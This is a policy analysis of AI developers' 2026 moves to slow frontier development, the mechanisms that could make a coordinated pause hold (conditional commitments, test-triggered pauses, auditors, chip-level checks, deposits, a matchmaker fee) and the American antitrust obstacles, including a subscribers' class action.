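Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving near a hidden precipice at 50 kilometres an hour instead of 90, and now thinks 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude remain before AI reaches the level he fears. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, which overlaps with the extra year or two that Amodei wanted in September. Both totals assume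 that each wait delays the next generation by its full length, but developers could reduce the delay by continuing their research with older models.

Amodei still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expected great benefits from the technology, and he believed companies could build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

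Mowshowitz points out that Amodei does not say clearly whether he would want a pause that included everyone. In June, Favaro and Clark had written that Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so. Amodei's worry about authoritarian states would not apply to a pause that those states joined, but his other two reasons would. A rival considering the June offer might now wonder whether it still stands.

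Altman and Brockman published their own statement a few hours after Amodei published his. They proposed limits on how much more intelligent AI may become than people, which society could relax as safety methods and human abilities improve. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. For the first threshold, they would focus on whether people can still monitor what the model is doing.

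They would measure progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so a lower number is better. OpenAI has decided to publish its figures over time even though they are commercially sensitive.

Publishing perplexity figures could help rivals judge each other's progress, but UA.News reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories calculate perplexity differently. For example, one model might divide a passage into 100 short pieces and assign each correct piece a probability of 1/4, while another divides it into 50 longer pieces and assigns each a probability of 1/16. Both models would assign the same probability to the whole passage, but their perplexities would be 4 and 16. Companies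 would need a common method before they could base a limit on perplexity. Even then, rivals would learn about a model from its published figure only after its developer had trained it.

Altman and Brockman complained that OpenAI was making important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". They were describing a lack of verification. Unlike Amodei, they did not say what part the government should play or what should happen to a company that broke the rules. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman, on X, called the proposal a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot.

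### Safety, self-interest and the lead over rivals

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, thinks Anthropic's warnings serve its business. In October 2025 he accused the company of "regulatory capture", or shaping regulation to protect itself from competitors. On 12 September 2026 he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, everyone would know they were after regulatory capture or trying to influence the election.

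Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, accepts that Amodei's second essay is clever but calls its central idea very dangerous. He argues that rules for companies with large legal teams let incumbents write the terms and shut out newcomers. He also thinks Amodei ignores the danger of giving officials the power to stop a company's work. Freedom Bunker quotes both objections.

Critics gained more grounds for criticism in October, when someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. One of the company's lobbyists then promised to revise it, including the part on whether federal rules would override state rules. In his November essay, Amodei said he wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed.

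Others doubt the charge. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Amodei and Clark were sincere and that their dispute with Sacks was about the nature of the technology. UA.News cites the economist Alex Tabarrok, who argues that companies usually capture regulators slowly and in private, whereas Anthropic is arguing its case in public.

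OpenAI's pause and Anthropic's delay partly meet Sacks's challenge, since neither company waited for a law. They don't refute him, because a company might accept a short delay to win rules that would protect it for years. The content of the rules is a better guide to whom they would benefit than anyone's sincerity. Compulsory audits would be hardest on a small company trying to reach the frontier, while a wait before using new models for research would most burden companies whose AI already does much of that research, including Anthropic.

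Restraint would still have some value if it came from self-interest. Many cartel agreements lasted for years even though their members wanted only profit. A developer that expected to gain from common limits would have a reason to keep to them, but also a reason to seek limits that hurt its rivals more than itself.

Anthropic's share price rose by 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches takes an earlier rise that morning as a sign that the market did not regard the six-week delay as a cost, but admits that index funds had to buy the shares at that day's close. The price rise is therefore weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

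Another objection is that restraint lets someone less careful take the lead. Berkowitz observes that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart in September. Amodei partly accepts this, arguing that democracies can slow down, but that if they slow by more than their lead, unrestrained Chinese projects will overtake them.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post applies the same reasoning to American companies. Suppose Anthropic puts the chance of a good outcome at 80 percent if it builds advanced AI quickly and at 60 percent if a rival does. Stopping alone would then seem to make a good outcome less likely. But OpenAI may believe the same about itself, and then each company races to keep the other from winning. This is close to what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity.

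Some critics want to end the race by law. Representative Greg Casar responded to Amodei's essay by promoting a bill he drafted with Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Under a ban, companies would not have to trust one another, but an American law would not by itself bind developers in China.

### Whether restraint spread

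Amodei believes good practices spread through what he calls a race to the top. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much a practice mattered to them.

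Events in autumn 2026 give this theory mixed support. OpenAI promised to admit evaluators on the same day Anthropic did, which fits the theory well. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead, and restraint that required larger sacrifices did not spread as visibly. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic tied its pause to the other's or to any step by Google. Google released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks, and one of its managers, Logan Kilpatrick, had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

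These steps were therefore not yet a coordinated pause. They were not quite a recovery of cooperation either, because the leading developers had never held back together before. The episode is better evidence of how restraint can begin after a scare than of how rivals restore an agreement that one of them has broken.

The companies' response to a breach also remains untested. Few of their promises are precise enough for a rival to prove that one has been broken. OpenAI's November statement did not commit it to any particular limit on intelligence, and Anthropic can start pretraining whenever it is satisfied with its own progress. The accord's deadlines are clearer. If a signatory has not hired an external auditor by 31 December, the White House and the other five companies will have to decide whether to object, wait or quietly lower their own standards.

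## Ways to make a renewed agreement hold, and the antitrust limits on them

Developers that want a firmer agreement than the White House accord, or want to restore a broken one, can choose among several commitment mechanisms. Each addresses only some causes of breakdown. In the United States, these mechanisms must also comply with antitrust law, which forbids many agreements among competitors.

### Promises that wait for enough signatures

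A developer can sign a conditional commitment that takes effect only once enough others have signed. Nobody has to slow down until then, so a developer gives up little by signing early.

Suppose six developers are racing, and each one that holds back loses 2 points but gives 1 point to all six, itself included, by making a disaster less likely. If the agreement needs all six signatures, every developer gets 4 points when they all sign and 0 when anyone refuses, so each has a reason to sign. If it needs only four signatures and four developers sign, those four get 2 points each. A fifth would get 3 points by signing but 4 by staying out and benefiting from the others' restraint.

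Requiring all six signatures prevents this free-riding, but it lets any one developer block the agreement. If each developer independently has a 90 percent chance of signing, the chance that all six sign is 53 percent, and the chance that at least four sign is 98 percent.

Conditional commitments can help after trust is gone, because no one has to stop first. Anthropic's June 2026 offer to slow down if its rivals verifiably did so was conditional in this way, but it gave them no text to sign. The main weakness of such commitments is that a developer can still gain by cheating once the agreement is in force. In the example, a developer that signs and then races in secret saves 2 points and loses only 1, so sustaining restraint requires something beyond the signatures.

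### Pauses that start with a failed test

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a test result starts the pause. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, describes its steps:

1. Developers have their frontier models tested for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. The other developers receive notice and pause work on similar models.
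4. During the pause, researchers investigate the capability and reduce the danger.
5. Work resumes once the models meet defined safety thresholds.

Agreeing in advance when a pause will start and end removes one source of the disputes over terms that ended many cartels. It also means that a developer whose model fails a safety test has not broken a promise, so its rivals have nothing to punish. If outsiders run the tests, even a developer with a bad record can rejoin without convincing anyone of its good intentions.

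The third step makes honest reporting easier. A developer that had to stop alone after a failed test would lose ground to its rivals and might hide the result, but it would lose less if they had to stop too. Much then depends on how "similar model" is defined, since a rival could claim that its own model is different to avoid stopping.

The scheme depends on accurate tests. Anthropic found that a quick test may not establish whether a model is safe or dangerous. Tests can also cause needless pauses by failing harmless models. Suppose six developers each test four harmless models a year, and each model has a 5 percent chance of failing. There is then a 71 percent chance of at least one needless pause in a year, and each such pause could stop all six developers. Requiring a second, independent test to confirm a failure reduces that chance to 6 percent, but it also means missing more dangerous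 models. If each test catches 90 percent of them, only 81 percent would fail both.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed could see a company's internal systems, training processes and safety practices, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. They could shorten the time it takes to detect a breach, and contradict a false rumour of a secret training run before it caused a sudden loss of trust.

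Evaluators inside companies may be most useful after cooperation has broken down, because developers' behavior during a race doesn't show which of them would be willing to stop. An evaluator could look for other evidence, such as a detailed plan for pausing. Suppose 80 percent of willing developers would have prepared such a plan, but only 20 percent of unwilling ones. A report that the plan exists should then raise a rival's confidence that the developer is willing to stop from 50 to 80 percent, which is above the two-thirds needed for restraint in the stag hunt.

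Evaluators depend on the company for access, however, and may miss whatever it withholds. Their findings also reassure rivals only if the evaluators can share them, which may conflict with the company's wish to protect its trade secrets.

A shared auditor could reduce this problem by reporting its verdict without the underlying details. In one version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Developers would then be less likely to disagree about whether a breach had occurred. Contrite tit for tat fails when they disagree about this. But a mistake by the auditor could halt the whole industry or let every company continue dangerous work.

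### Checks built into the chips

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a proposed technology for checking how developers use their computing power. An extra processor attached to each AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, would provide reliable evidence of what the chip had computed and could block forbidden work.

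Inspectors would have to check that nobody had altered the devices. Aarne and Petrie suggest closely testing a random sample of perhaps one in a thousand. This would expose a large secret project more reliably than a small one. The chance of finding at least one compromised device would be 63 percent for a batch of 1,000, but only about 10 percent for a batch of 100.

Agreements that rely on chips can be verification-based or ruleset-based. Under a verification-based agreement, the chips provide evidence of compliance, and members can leave if they see a breach. Under a ruleset-based agreement, the chips themselves block forbidden work, such as training a very large model that has not passed safety checks, and changing the rules requires approval from all or most members.

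Aarne and Petrie argue that a verification-based agreement is probably more stable than a ruleset, even though it is easier to leave. If one member leaves, the others can follow just as quickly, so the first gains only a small lead. Under a ruleset, a member that secretly finds a way around the restrictions can race while its rivals' chips still limit them.

Their model has two states or blocs, and each gets 1 if both keep the agreement. If one leaves, the other follows, and they race. Winning is worth W, while losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. Let d be the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and p the chance that the first to leave wins if it doesn't. Staying is the better choice when

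W(1 − d)p < 1.

Aarne and Petrie consider it reasonable to assume that W is at most 1.5 and d at least 10 percent. Staying is then better as long as p is below 74 percent. But the limit changes quickly with the assumptions:

| Value of winning (W) | Limit on p if d is 10% | Limit on p if d is 33% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 74% | 100% |
| 2 | 56% | 75% |
| 3 | 37% | 50% |

Even if the other side responds at once, the first to leave still wins about half the time, so verification cannot save an agreement whose limit is below 50 percent. By Aarne and Petrie's own inequality, the agreement is stable at any p once d, the chance of catastrophe, exceeds 1 − 1/W, not 1/W as they state. For a W of 3, the threshold is 67 percent rather than 33.

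### Is an agreement that is easy to leave more stable?

Suppose W is 1.5 and d is 10 percent. If the first member to leave a verification-based agreement wins 55 percent of the time, leaving is worth 0.74, less than the 1 from staying. If a member that gets around a ruleset wins 85 percent of the time, getting around it is worth 1.15. These numbers support Aarne and Petrie's argument, but they assume that the member succeeds in getting around the rules.

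If a failed attempt is always discovered and starts an even race, the offender gets only 0.68, so trying is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 69 percent. If failed attempts stay secret and leave the offender no worse off, any chance of success makes trying worthwhile. The argument therefore depends on whether members can look for weaknesses in the chips without being noticed. A few engineers working on chips that their own government controls probably could.

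Fear could also end an agreement that is easy to leave, because a nervous member may want to leave before its rival does. Suppose both members decide at the same moment, and each has an even chance of winning if both leave. If the first to leave wins 55 percent of the time, a member should leave only if it thinks its rival is more than 79 percent likely to be leaving. If the first to leave wins 70 percent of the time, that threshold falls to 17 percent. Shrinking the head start a member gets by leaving first therefore reduces both the temptation to cheat and the danger of panic.

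The argument is weaker for companies. A developer that comes second usually still has customers, so losing may be worth 0.5 instead of 0. If W is 1.5 and d is 10 percent, this lowers the limit on p from 74 to 61 percent. A company may also give less weight to a catastrophe than a state would.

Even an agreement that is unlikely to fail can be dangerous if it does. Members of a verification-based agreement keep large amounts of unrestricted computing power, which they could use for forbidden work as soon as the agreement ended. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that the resulting race could be sudden and dangerous. A ruleset would slow such a collapse because members could not switch off the restrictions quickly.

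Chip checks can help restore an agreement if the breach has not given the offender too large an advantage. Aarne and Petrie suggest that an offender could accept more intrusive inspections for a time. This might be necessary because members who discovered one secret data centre would wonder how many more there were. If a member said it had lost some chips, disabling them remotely might restore the others' confidence.

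With the same values of W and d, an offender whose chance of winning had risen to 80 percent could expect 1.08 from racing, so it would want more than 1 to return. The others could offer it better terms, as Aarne and Petrie suggest doing to persuade a leader to join. But if members expected an offender to get more than 1 for returning, the offer would reward breaking the agreement. Requiring the offender to give up its lead avoids this, though the offender may refuse.

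The main weakness of these chips is that nearly all the world's computing power would still lack the extra processor when the first of them arrived, so inspectors would have to track older chips in other ways.

### Deposits and a paid matchmaker

Developers could each leave a deposit with a third party and lose it if they broke the agreement. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, a developer gains at most 2 points by racing, so a deposit worth more than 2 points is enough to deter racing if all breaches are detected. If only half are detected, the deposit must be worth more than 4 points.

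If developers forfeit a deposit when they break the agreement, a large enough deposit makes restraint the better choice whatever the rival does, so it can work between developers that no longer trust each other. A developer that broke an earlier agreement and wanted to rejoin could put down a larger deposit than the others. But someone has to decide whether a breach has occurred, and if a company thinks that winning the race is worth more than all its assets, no deposit it could afford would deter it.

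A proposal from June 2026 charges AI companies for helping each other. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, imagines an independent matchmaker that pairs companies to share computing power, data and discoveries. Such deals speed up AI, so the matchmaker charges a fee equal to the expected harm and spends it on alignment research. The name refers to the economist Arthur Pigou, who proposed taxing activities that harm others. The fee is

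λ × exp(−λτ) × D × 2(k − 1)/μ.

Here D is the damage from a disaster, τ is the time spent on safety research before release, and λ is the rate at which that research reduces the danger. A deal multiplies the companies' value by k, and μ is the rate at which their value grows with or without a deal.

For example, if λ is 0.2 a year, τ is 3 years, D is $1 trillion, k is 1.05 and μ is 0.5 a year, the fee is about $22 billion. Two companies worth $1 trillion each would gain $100 billion from the deal, so they could easily pay. But they would use the matchmaker only if arranging the same deal themselves cost more than $22 billion. Kapelko argues that direct deals are expensive because companies must find assets that fit together, agree on intellectual property and check each other's compliance, but costs above $22 billion are hard to believe. If D were $10 trillion, the fee would exceed the value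 of the deal, and the matchmaker would collect nothing.

Kapelko would exclude companies that bypass the matchmaker from future deals. This should deter them if they expect many more deals and the remaining companies respect the exclusion. But two companies that have learned to work together could keep doing so, and would then lose less from exclusion than Kapelko's calculation implies.

The proposal also fails if too much of the research it pays for makes AI more capable. Kapelko proves that if the overlap between safety and capabilities research exceeds a critical level, safety research can't outpace the race, however many deals are made. Under a stricter measure of safety progress, a very large number of deals is harmful even if the overlap is small.

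The matchmaker addresses a shortage of safety research and gives rivals a reason to keep dealing with each other, which might help after a quarrel. But even if everything worked, it would not make a pause hold, because no company would have to slow down.

### A law that binds every developer

Congress could require every frontier developer to stop when its models passed certain capability thresholds. Felstead calls legislation the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. A law with penalties reduces what a developer gains by racing while others stop. It also deals with outsiders better than the other mechanisms do, because it covers companies that would never sign an agreement.

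Such a law would work even if developers didn't trust each other, and it would still bind them after a quarrel. But it would not apply in China, and Congress might be slow to change outdated thresholds.

### Why American law may forbid a pause

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements among competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without considering the reasons for them.

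Agreements to restrict output are a standard example of agreements that courts condemn without weighing their benefits, because they are so likely to harm competition. If several developers agree to stop training and releasing models, a court could see that as restricting output, and would then not ask whether the pause had prevented a disaster.

Safety might not be an adequate defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided in favour of competition, and an industry could not exempt itself because it thought competition was dangerous.

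Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people outside any transaction. The scale of the harm distinguishes AI from engineering more clearly than who bears it, since an unsafe bridge also endangers people who never hired the engineer.

### When good enforcement is evidence

A Section 1 case requires an agreement. A developer that pauses entirely by its own choice has not made one, even if its rivals later do the same. To make a pause hold, however, developers need the very features that would help a plaintiff prove that they agreed:

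- A duty to notify rivals creates a record of competitors telling each other when they will stop work.
- Verification shows what each developer promised, because inspectors need terms to check.
- Penalties show that the developers were not free to act as they liked.

The antitrust risk therefore tends to rise with the strength of a private commitment, as Felstead's comparison of different forms of pause suggests:

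| Form of pause | Antitrust risk | What rivals can rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself | Low | Little, since any of them can resume at will |
| Each contracts separately with a shared auditor | Intermediate, because one company's failed test still stops another's work | The auditor's tests and decisions |
| Developers sign a formal agreement | High | Agreed terms, checks and penalties |
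| A law requires the pause | Largely disappears | Public enforcement, within the country |

This conflict is less serious in a stag hunt, where each developer might only need to publish an outside audit, without promising anything to the others. In a prisoner's dilemma, developers need penalties, which are the hardest measures to defend in court.

Legal uncertainty can discourage even lawful cooperation. A plaintiff who wins an antitrust case can recover three times the actual loss, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials do not. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have limited their 2025 tests of each other's models to public ones because they feared regulators. OpenAI's promise to assist a careful rival could create the same uncertainty, since the rival would presumably have to agree to the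 help.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. They seek to represent other subscribers across the country, and claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

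They rely mainly on public evidence, such as Amodei's essay and the supportive replies from Altman, Musk and Hassabis on the same day. They also cite the July statement in which the employees mentioned "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone.

The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by its own choice, and they do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says that AI could kill everyone if private agreements between these companies control its safety. In a passage that CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes, the plaintiffs argue that competitors may not decide among themselves that "competition is too dangerous", which is close to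 the *Professional Engineers* ruling.

The public statements alone look like weak evidence of an agreement to restrict output, because they set no speed, date or penalty. Private messages could matter more if the plaintiffs obtain them, especially since OpenAI's Chris Lehane has said three of the companies had been working together on safety for weeks. The suit also shows that companies can face the legal risk of a joint slowdown even when their promises are too vague to produce one.

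By mid-November the case was still mostly procedural. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other companies and invoked arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides a dispute instead of a court. The plaintiffs opposed this in late October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). A judge then refused to let SpaceXAI split off (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That decision does not settle whether the alleged agreement existed or was illegal.

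### Guidance or an exemption

Federal officials could reduce the uncertainty without a new law. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their joint guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024. By June 2026 they had opened a public inquiry into new guidance, and several respondents asked the agencies to protect cooperation on AI safety. A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which the department gives its view of a particular plan.

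Neither would give developers complete protection, because guidance about what federal officials intend to do doesn't stop subscribers or states from suing.

Existing laws offer only partial protection from antitrust liability. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act places qualifying joint research under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts exchanges about cyber threats from antitrust law. Felstead suggests extending the research act to pauses that demonstrably reduce risk, and using the cybersecurity act as a model for sharing information about dangerous AI models.

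In his September essay, Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. Altman replied that companies didn't have to wait for an exemption to begin, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by early October, AI companies had still asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

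### The case against an exemption

Developers could use a safety agreement to hide ordinary collusion. Suppose each developer trains three generations of models a year, at $5 billion per generation. If they all agreed to train only one, each would save $10 billion a year and could keep charging customers for older models. They might want such an agreement even if it did nothing for safety, and outsiders could not tell their motive from the agreement's text.

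Exchanging information, as most convicted cartels did, would help AI developers collude as well as cooperate on safety. Developers that shared their training and release plans for safety reasons would also learn when they could raise prices or delay an expensive project with little risk from competitors.

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said, as a personal opinion, that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when AI companies seek an antitrust exemption while also lobbying for regulation (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He is concerned that established companies could use the rules to keep out newcomers and the exemption to stop competing with each other.

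Other current and former officials doubt that companies need an exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. He also alluded to a 2014 policy statement that supports sharing technical information about cyber threats.

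That reassurance helps with sharing jailbreaks and warnings, which developers already do. It helps less with a pause because, according to Mondaq, the 2014 statement does not necessarily settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

Felstead supports a narrow exemption but opposes a general one. He would require any permitted restriction to be transparent, temporary and open to review, and suggests allowing it only in response to specific triggers, such as a newly discovered dangerous capability. A pause that followed a failed test could meet those conditions, especially if outsiders ran the test. A general promise to slow down would be less likely to meet them, because no particular finding would start it or show when it should end.
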